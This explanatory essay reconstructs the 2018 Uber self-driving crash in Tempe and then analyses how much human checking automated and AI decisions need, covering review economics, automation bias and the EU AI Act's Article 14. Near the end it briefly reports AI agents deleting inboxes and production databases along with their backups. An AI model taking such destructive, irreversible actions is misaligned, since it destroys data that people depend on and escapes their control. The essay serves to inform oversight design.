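When a self-driving car misjudges what is on the road, a person may have only a second or two to correct it. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo SUV being tested by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself when it hit and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was looking down towards her phone.

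The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates the causes of accidents but does not assign blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds

The car carried radars, cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Software combined their data, labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted where it would go. The software generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane, and it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. It also used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded them whenever the label changed.

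The car was in the right lane, travelling at about 44 mph, when its radar first detected the woman:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
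| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time. The software needed at least two positions to calculate her direction, but each new label left it with only one, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for the software to record several positions, it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle travelling along the left lane. Neither prediction put her in the car's path. The software detected that she was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact and planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room.

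The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted her path, because its designers had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. It could have predicted such a crossing from her movement, but only if it had kept the label "pedestrian" from one moment to the next.

Probabilistic and rule-based parts together caused this failure. The labels were estimates, and they unsurprisingly wavered over a person with a bicycle at night. The fixed rule to discard old positions would have been harmless with stable labels, but because the labels kept changing, it discarded the best evidence of where she was going. A much simpler program that ignored the labels and extended a line through her past positions would probably have predicted the crossing.

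Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran a newer version on the sensor data from the crash, and the software recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. That version included other improvements, so the simulation can't show how much keeping the history helped.

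### One second without braking

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake, because Uber had programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, for any situation that required very hard or sudden braking. During that second the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the car gave her no alert when the delay began.

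After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently. This was a reasonable worry. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars in 25 of their 37 earlier crashes and incidents, though that figure doesn't show how many of the test cars had braked unnecessarily.

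Besides the delay, Uber limited how hard the car could brake (7 metres per second squared) and how quickly the braking could build up (5 metres per second cubed), so it took 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum braking allowed. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was roughly 22 metres away when it recognised the emergency. If it had begun braking at once within those limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later removed the delay and let braking build up four times as fast. By the same rough calculation, those changes would have cut the impact speed to about 24 mph.

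The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but when Thatcham Research, a British research centre, tested the same model on a closed course with a moving dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

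Uber's restrictions reduced false alarms but increased misses, as raising any alarm's threshold does. The operator was supposed to catch those misses. The student pilots with the miss-prone drone alarm had a similar job and coped by watching their gauges more, but frequent misses gave them a reason to stay alert.

### How long the operator had

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The road was lit and nothing blocked the view. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the operator could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. Because an attentive person might have spotted the woman earlier, investigators estimated that such a person had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start to respond.

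That is enough for an ordinary driver, but someone supervising a car also has to decide whether it is about to brake by itself. Waiting one second to see what the car would do would have used up about half of the operator's 1.9 seconds. Some drivers learn to anticipate a particular car's mistakes. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a user of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta recalls seeing a woman waiting to cross and feeling sure that the car would try to hit her, and it then tried to. Uber's operators could do this too if they knew which situations the software handled badly, but the woman in Tempe would have looked to them like any other pedestrian.

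An earlier alert might not have helped much either. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. If she had taken that long to respond to an alert at the start of the delay, the car would already have hit the woman.

### Why people are poor at watching machines

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the operator's position 35 years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She wrote that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts that the designers can't automate. The person then has to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong, which is often when the job is hardest.

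Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) argues that supervising a self-driving car is this kind of task, because the driver has to stay alert for a long time to catch rare and unpredictable hazards.

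Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes an experiment that measured the effect. Sixty licensed drivers sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes, about as long as the Tempe car had been on public roads. They didn't have to steer or use the pedals, only watch for vehicles that had stopped dangerously at intersections or were intruding into their lane. The researchers told them that the car could not detect these hazards. Even in the first ten minutes, the drivers' accuracy was at best close to 88%, and it fell by 7% to 21% over the whole drive.

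These drivers knew that the car would miss the hazards, so they had good reason to keep looking. Operators of a good system have less reason to, and the NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting a system's failures when it seldom fails. The Tempe operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. If all 73 runs went without a serious problem, the (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) formula puts the chance of a problem on the next run at 1 in 75. It would be hard to stay alert for something that unlikely, but a 1 in 75 chance of a serious accident per run would be far too high for a car.

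But ordinary drivers miss hazards too. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) report that simulator studies have generally found no major difference in hazard perception between people who drive and those who supervise automation. In one 40-minute study, the two groups did about equally well overall, but the supervisors' performance declined more steeply.

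Their own experiment suggests that people react later when supervising a car than when driving it. Forty-eight drivers in Leeds drove through a simulated town, both by hand and with a system that steered and kept to the speed limit. When driving by hand, most reacted before a possible danger, such as a pedestrian walking towards the road, became a real one, but when supervising they tended to wait until it did. In Tempe, waiting until the woman entered the car's lane would have been too late.

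Someone who takes over also needs to know what is going on. Bainbridge reports that plant operators who controlled a process by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. A driver needs much less time, but *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* notes that a sudden failure may not allow even that. It adds that drivers can lose awareness without a phone or another distraction, because their minds wander during monotonous tasks. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

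Bainbridge also warned that manual skills decay without practice, so a person who mostly watches may be clumsy when they have to take over. This seems to have mattered less in Tempe, where the NTSB ruled out the operator's driving experience as a factor. Another of her ironies, that a supervisor can't check a computer that makes better decisions than they do, applies only weakly, because anyone looking at the road could have seen what the software couldn't recognise.

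Two of her recommendations apply closely to the crash. She wrote that automatic systems should fail obviously, whereas Uber's car continued smoothly at about 44 mph while its labels changed back and forth. She also thought that failures developing within a few seconds required a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost, and that nobody should build the system if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. The Volvo had an automatic response of this kind, but Uber had turned it off.

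### The operator and the company

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Her account was streaming a television show the whole time. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. She had put the phone in place before setting off, so fading attention alone doesn't explain this. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and came during the first lap, more than 23 minutes before the crash, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened.

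The NTSB nevertheless called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully as they get used to it working. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision of operators, and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no safety experience.

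Uber banned phones and pointed a camera at each operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. The company should have known that the ban wasn't enough, since even its infrequent checks had caught 18 operators breaking it between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

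About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one. If two people each look away a third of the time, independently, both are looking away only a ninth of the time. A second person could have helped less than this suggests, because they had spent some of the time making notes on a laptop, or more, because few people would watch television while working next to a colleague.

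The NTSB also cited the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing. An attentive operator, the Volvo's own brakes, or software that remembered where the woman had been would each probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The operator was responsible for only the first of these, but she probably could have avoided the crash by watching the road, unlike the drivers who *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* says are unfairly blamed for unavoidable crashes.

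When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. It also kept the Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber reported that removing the one-second delay had not led to more false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so the result is weak evidence of how the change would have worked at 45 mph.

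### Three ways to involve a person

In 2026, people help automated cars in three main ways, which differ in who has to notice that something is wrong:

| Arrangement | Who has to notice | What the car must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| A driver supervises constantly | The driver | Drive, but not necessarily recognise its own mistakes |
| A driver takes over on request | The car | Recognise that it needs help early enough for the driver to respond |
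| Remote staff help a driverless car | The car | Recognise that it needs help, and stay safe until an answer arrives |

Engineers call driving automation that needs constant supervision Level 2. The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver remains responsible for spotting hazards. Because the driver is supposed to catch everything, the car can fail without warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes a December 2022 crash in which a car with such a system hit an engineering vehicle at roadworks. The road was straight and well lit, but the driver had relied too much on the system, which gave no warning. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* likewise says that drivers can't count on such a car to warn them early enough that it is reaching its limits.

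Some Level 2 systems now let drivers take their hands off the wheel in certain situations, such as on motorways. Lee and colleagues mention a recent study in which drivers reacted more slowly to silent failures when their hands were off the wheel. Hands-off driving therefore makes the driver a weaker safeguard, although the system depends on the driver just as much.

At Level 3, the driver can stop watching the road but must be ready to take over when the car alerts them. This avoids the vigilance problem only if the car can detect when the driver is needed. Uber's car sounded an early alert before leaving its mapped area, because a fixed rule could compare its position with the map's boundary. No such rule could detect that the car had mistaken a person for a vehicle, and its alert about the woman came 0.2 seconds before impact. A car may therefore be good at detecting limits that its designers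 specified but poor at detecting errors in its own estimates.

In 2019, according to the NTSB, Waymo was the only company with a California permit to test cars with nobody in the driver's seat, and it hadn't yet begun. Its driverless taxis have since carried paying passengers in several American cities. When the software can't determine how to proceed, for example because roadworks block the lane, the car can send a question to staff elsewhere, who look through its cameras and answer or suggest a route. The software still does the driving.

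Remote staff don't have to watch an uneventful road for hours, but they join each situation without having seen what led up to it, and the connection takes time and may fail. The car therefore has to be able to slow down or stop safely without them. Remote help suits a car stuck behind a lorry, but it can't prevent a collision two seconds away. It also doesn't help when the car's software makes an error with high confidence, because the car then won't request help.

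Uber's software changed the woman's label several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact in Tempe, a sign that the classification was uncertain. A rule that slowed the car whenever a nearby object's label kept changing might have given everyone more time to react. It would also have slowed the car for some harmless objects, so Uber would have had to decide how many false alarms to accept.

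## How much human checking a deployment needs

Uber relied on one person to catch each of its car's mistakes within seconds. A company that automates office work can instead check all, some or none of the decisions, before or after they take effect. Which decisions it should check depends first on whether a rule or an estimate produced them.

### Testing rules and sampling estimates

A fixed rule needs testing before release. Suppose a shop's software refunds purchases made within the last 30 days. A tester tries purchases that are 29, 30 and 31 days old. If the software handles all three correctly, the shop doesn't need to test them again unless the software changes. The tester should take the expected results from the shop's published policy, because tests based on the code would pass even if the code were wrong.

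The shop should also rerun every test after each change, including tests of parts that nobody meant to change. A programmer who allows 60 days for Christmas presents might accidentally allow 60 days all year, and the old test of a 31-day-old purchase would catch the mistake.

Tests cover only the situations someone thought of. Tests on properly connected terminals, for example, would have missed Horizon's Callendar Square fault. So a shop with well-tested rules still needs someone to investigate disputed results and handle exceptions like that of the couple whose broken blender was a wedding present.

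A language model that decides refunds could pass the same three tests and then fail when a customer words the request differently. Besides testing before release, it needs two kinds of checking for as long as it runs. The shop should carefully review a random sample of decisions to measure how often the system is wrong, and check the riskiest decisions before paying to catch individual errors. It should keep these results separate, because the error rate among risky decisions overstates the overall rate.

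### When a check pays for itself

Checking an output is worth the cost when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the share of errors the checker catches and corrects, *L* is the loss from an error that gets through, and *c* is the cost of one check.

Suppose the shop's model makes 10,000 refund decisions and 2% of them are wrong. A reviewer catches 70% of errors, each uncaught error costs $100, and each check costs $1. The average check saves 0.02 × 0.7 × $100 = $1.40, which is more than it costs. Checking every decision catches 140 of the 200 errors and saves $14,000 at a cost of $10,000, for a net gain of $4,000.

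The shop can do better if it knows which decisions are more likely to be wrong. Suppose the model gives each decision a confidence score, and the 2,000 least certain decisions contain 80% of the errors. Of those, 8% are wrong, so a check that costs $1 saves $5.60 on average. Only 0.5% of the other 8,000 are wrong, so a check there saves an average of 35 cents. Checking only the 2,000 catches 112 errors and saves $9,200 after the cost of the checks.

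| What the reviewer checks | Share of errors caught when checked | Errors caught | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 70% | 140 | $4,000 |
| The 2,000 least certain, containing 80% of errors | 70% | 112 | $9,200 |
| The 2,000 least certain, containing 20% of errors | 70% | 28 | $800 |
| All 10,000 | 50% | 100 | $0 |
| The 2,000 least certain, containing 80% of errors | 50% | 80 | $6,000 |

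The third row shows the result if the confidence scores are useless. The 2,000 selected decisions then contain only their proportional share of the errors, and the shop would do better to check everything. Checking just those 2,000 is better only if they contain more than about 43% of the errors.

Confidence scores don't always separate right answers from wrong ones well enough for this, as Rabanser and colleagues found with some of the newest agents. The shop can test its scores by carefully reviewing, say, 400 of the decisions it would normally leave unchecked. It should find about 2 errors if the scores are as good as assumed, and about 8 if they are useless.

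In the last two rows, the reviewer tires, as people who supervise automated cars do, and catches only half of the errors. Checking every decision then gains nothing. A reviewer who sees only the uncertain decisions is also less likely to tire, because there are fewer of them and about one in 12 is wrong, compared with one in 50 of all decisions.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar arrangement for SNAP, the American food aid programme, in which AI flags doubtful payments and people review them. In the standard version, the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect and reviewers correct 80% of those, so 64% get corrected. When the AI flagged only 60%, 17 of the jurisdictions that run the programme reached the target if they reviewed only flagged payments. The number was also 17 when reviewers corrected only 60% instead, so weaker review did about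 as much damage as weaker detection. If jurisdictions also reviewed some unflagged payments in the ordinary way, 25 reached the target with the weaker AI and 24 with the weaker reviewers, because this caught errors that the AI had missed.

### How well people catch a machine's errors

The assumption that reviewers catch 70% of errors may be optimistic. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts on an AI system that rates teaching videos. The researchers planted errors among the system's ratings and asked the experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They often noticed a problem without acting on it. They revised their own ratings only slightly more often after a planted error (21%) than after a correct rating (17%).

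If the refund reviewer performed like these experts, and each correct decision they wrongly rejected cost $5 to sort out, checking everything would lose the shop about $6,100. Checking only the 2,000 least certain decisions would still gain about $4,100. Refunds are probably easier to judge than teaching, but a shop that assumes 70% without measuring it could be paying for checks that lose money. It can measure its reviewers by planting errors, as the researchers did.

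One reason people miss errors is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice, or the absence of a warning, over other available evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% of those using it did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted it. Among pilots using a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

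*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found a similar effect in radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
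|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct suggestions may explain part of each gap by raising accuracy, but wrong ones can also lower it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy well below baseline. A hospital therefore can't use its doctors' unaided accuracy to estimate how many of a machine's errors they will catch.

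Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people don't look at the contradicting evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they see it and follow the machine anyway. Making reviewers open the customer's order before they approve a refund may help with weak bias but not strong bias. Some students in the spacecraft experiment accepted the wrong diagnosis even after opening every reading they needed to reject it, so a log of what reviewers opened is poor evidence that they checked it.

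Research that Jovchevski and colleagues summarise suggests the bias is worse when a system recommends a specific action instead of supporting the analysis, and when it gives no confidence level for individual cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, and that showing the system's reasons doesn't consistently help.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several remedies. Reviewers can make their own judgement before they see the machine's, and give a reason whether they agree or disagree. Managers can keep workloads low enough for reviewers to think, and audit a sample of approvals for rubber-stamping. Most of these remedies make each check slower and so more expensive, which is another reason to do fewer checks and choose them well.

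How thorough each check should be also depends on the risk. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts containing figures from companies' financial statements. Some drafts had a planted error, and the reviewer could look up a limited number of lines in the original statement. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. The first lookup helped most because the reviewer had some idea where to look, and each later one added eight or nine percentage points.

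If the refund reviewer improved at the same rate and each lookup cost 50 cents, the first lookup on an average decision would be worthwhile because it would save 64 cents, but the second would save only about 16 cents. For the least certain decisions, where errors are four times as common, each of the nine lookups would save more than it cost. People may not improve at the same rate as this AI reviewer, but they are also likely to look first where they expect a problem.

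### How many clean trials a reliability claim needs

Before release, a developer may say that a system makes an error in fewer than one case in a thousand. Suppose a shop tests the system on *n* cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*.

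Fifty trials without an error support an upper limit of only 6% on the error rate. A limit of 1% takes 300 error-free trials, and a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one error occurs, the shop needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the 0.1% limit.

These numbers hold only if the person marking the test recognises every error. A marker who catches 70% of errors would need about 4,300 clean trials to support the 0.1% limit. The trials also have to resemble real use. Repeating a hundred requests thirty times each does not give 3,000 independent trials, because a model that handles a request correctly once is more likely to do so again. Changing the model or its instructions weakens the old evidence, and a cautious organisation would restart the count.

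Random trials are an inefficient way to test a rule that people can read. Checking three thousand payslips from ordinary weeks would not reveal the month-end bug, but a tester who reads the rule can immediately try a week that straddles two months. Nobody can read a learned system to find the conditions under which it fails, so testers have to rely more on large samples.

### Noticing that a system has got worse

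A system that passed its tests can become less accurate without anyone announcing it, for example because its supplier updates the model or customers start asking about something new. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how large a loss people notice. Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was right either 75% or 90% of the time. After a training phase, the aid's accuracy either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning for 100 trials. Participants checked the aid's individual answers and pressed a button if they thought it had got worse.

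| Trials so far | Loss at which half report a failure, aid starting at 75% | Same, aid starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

By the end, people needed a larger loss before they reported a failure in the aid that had started out better. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good record makes people dismiss the first extra errors as chance. But people with the worse aid were also quicker to report losses that hadn't happened. Under the researchers' statistical model, a typical participant had about a 31% chance of falsely reporting a failure by the hundredth trial with an unchanged 75% aid, compared with 9% with an unchanged 90% aid.

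These participants knew that the aid might get worse, and part of their task was to watch for it. Office staff would probably take longer to notice a decline. If the refund model's error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, a random sample of a hundred decisions would contain only about two more errors, and reviewers would miss some of them.

Counting errors in a random sample works better than relying on impressions if the sample is large enough. Suppose the shop carefully reviews 100 random decisions a month and investigates if it finds four or more errors. It would raise a false alarm about one month in seven and still miss a doubling of the error rate in more than 40% of months. With 1,000 decisions and a threshold of 30 errors, it would raise false alarms in about 2% of months and detect a doubling about 95% of the time.

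### Undoing, stopping and taking time

An error costs less if someone can undo it. Suppose the shop later recovers enough money from wrong refunds to cut the average loss from $100 to $40. Checking all 10,000 decisions would then lose the shop $4,400 overall, while checking only the 2,000 least certain would still gain it about $2,500.

Some actions can't be undone. TechTarget mentions recent cases of AI agents deleting entire email inboxes, or production databases along with their backups. If one deletion request in 10,000 is wrong and destroys data worth $1 million, the average loss is $100 per request, and a reviewer who catches 70% of errors saves $70 of that. A company should check every such request, however confident the agent seems. It could also reduce the loss directly by keeping backups that the agent can't reach.

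The break-even rule doesn't specify whose losses count. If the model wrongly refuses a refund, the customer loses the money. Subpostmasters usually had to cover Horizon's false shortfalls themselves, so the Post Office had little financial reason to look for the errors. A company that counts only its own losses will check too little. Average losses are also a poor guide when one error can send someone to prison, and a society may reasonably insist on a check in such cases even if it costs more than it saves.

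A reviewer who finds an error needs the authority to stop the decision, and somebody needs the authority to stop the whole system when errors become too frequent. In Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026), Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says the business leader who approved an agent should answer for its results, and the head of information security should be responsible for its controls, including how quickly the company can stop it. Knowing when to stop an agent is hard if nobody can see what it is doing. The article describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Stopping an agent is also realistic only if the company has another way to get the work done, such as staff who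 still know how to process refunds.

Checking also takes time. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour, $1 pays for a two-minute check, and 10,000 checks take 333 hours. If the shop has one reviewer working 160 hours a month, that person has less than a minute for each decision. Checking only the 2,000 least certain decisions for two minutes each would take 67 hours, which one person can manage.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors made under an unreasonable workload aren't automation bias. They discuss Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to produce lists of potential targets during the war in Gaza. Evidence suggests that analysts often approved its targets with minimal scrutiny, sometimes within seconds. The researchers say that if the analysts had no time to verify a target, the wrongful use of the system was to blame. Training reviewers to resist automation bias would not solve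 that problem.

### What Article 14 requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for recruitment, credit assessment, education and law enforcement, and AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. A shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk. The Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, so the Act probably wouldn't cover an accounting system like Horizon.

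*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected performance;
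- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage, has an extra rule that nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If two reviewers each catch 70% of false matches and their errors are independent, together they would catch 91%. They would catch fewer if the machine's result influenced them both. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, even though false matches can do great harm in those areas.

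The article covers reversal, authority and the limits of the system, but it sets no minimum for how many errors people must catch. Its treatment of automation bias is weak because it relies on awareness, which may not be enough, just as a warning wasn't enough for some students in the spacecraft experiment. A company could train its reviewers and give them a stop button, and they could still miss half of the errors. A regulator could argue that such a system is not "effectively" overseen, but the article gives no way to measure effectiveness.

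Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit. Preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities took longer than planned, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates do not depend on when the standards are ready.

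Systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Some systems may therefore operate for years without having to meet Article 14.

### How much autonomy IT teams grant

IT teams have been early users of AI agents. In May 2026, the analyst Bob Laliberte surveyed 330 IT professionals about AI in networking decisions. According to TechTarget, 28.5% reported that AI acted autonomously, while 60% had AI recommend actions that a person then triggers. Another 10% used it only for recommendations and 1.2% only for alerts. In his earlier surveys, about 20% reported autonomous actions and another 20% used AI only for alerts. Teams have therefore become more willing to let AI act, though mostly with a person starting the action.

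Other surveys are harder to compare because their questions differ. Several come from companies that sell IT products, including Dynatrace's *The Pulse of Agentic AI 2026*, one by Cisco (2026), and one by Riverbed. Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (2026) reports the Riverbed results. TechTarget's *10 insights on AI adoption in network operations* (2026) includes figures from the research firm IDC.

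| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dynatrace | 919 senior leaders | People verify 69% of agents' decisions |
| IDC | 516 | 46% want network tools that decide and act, 41% want tools that only guide |
| Riverbed | 1,200 | 77% say their organisation hesitates to let AI make operational decisions without human approval |
| Cisco | 1,396 | 24% endorse full autonomy with no human oversight |

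According to IT Brief, 13% of organisations in Dynatrace's survey used fully autonomous agents, 23% used only supervised ones, and 64% used a mix. Cisco's 24% is hard to take literally, because Cisco also says all its respondents wanted approval gates and ways to override the system.

In Riverbed's survey, 90% of respondents wanted to move towards autonomous IT operations within two years, but only 19% of their operations were automated. 51% said they lacked enough oversight of their agents' performance. The technical specialists who run the systems favoured supervision more than their leaders did. They may see more of the failures, though they may also have more to lose from automation.

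Many organisations have nevertheless removed approvals. In the survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. About three in ten organisations would let an agent make unchecked changes to a production environment, the systems that customers and staff depend on. Such changes can be hard to reverse, so by the break-even rule, the requirement to approve them should be among the last a company gives up.

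Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) covers a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at large companies. Respondents were asked whether the systems their teams use can act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. For chatbots and virtual agents, 59% said yes, compared with 56% for robotic process automation, which usually follows fixed rules. They reported giving probabilistic systems about as much freedom as rule-based ones, though their answers reflect what they believed their teams did.
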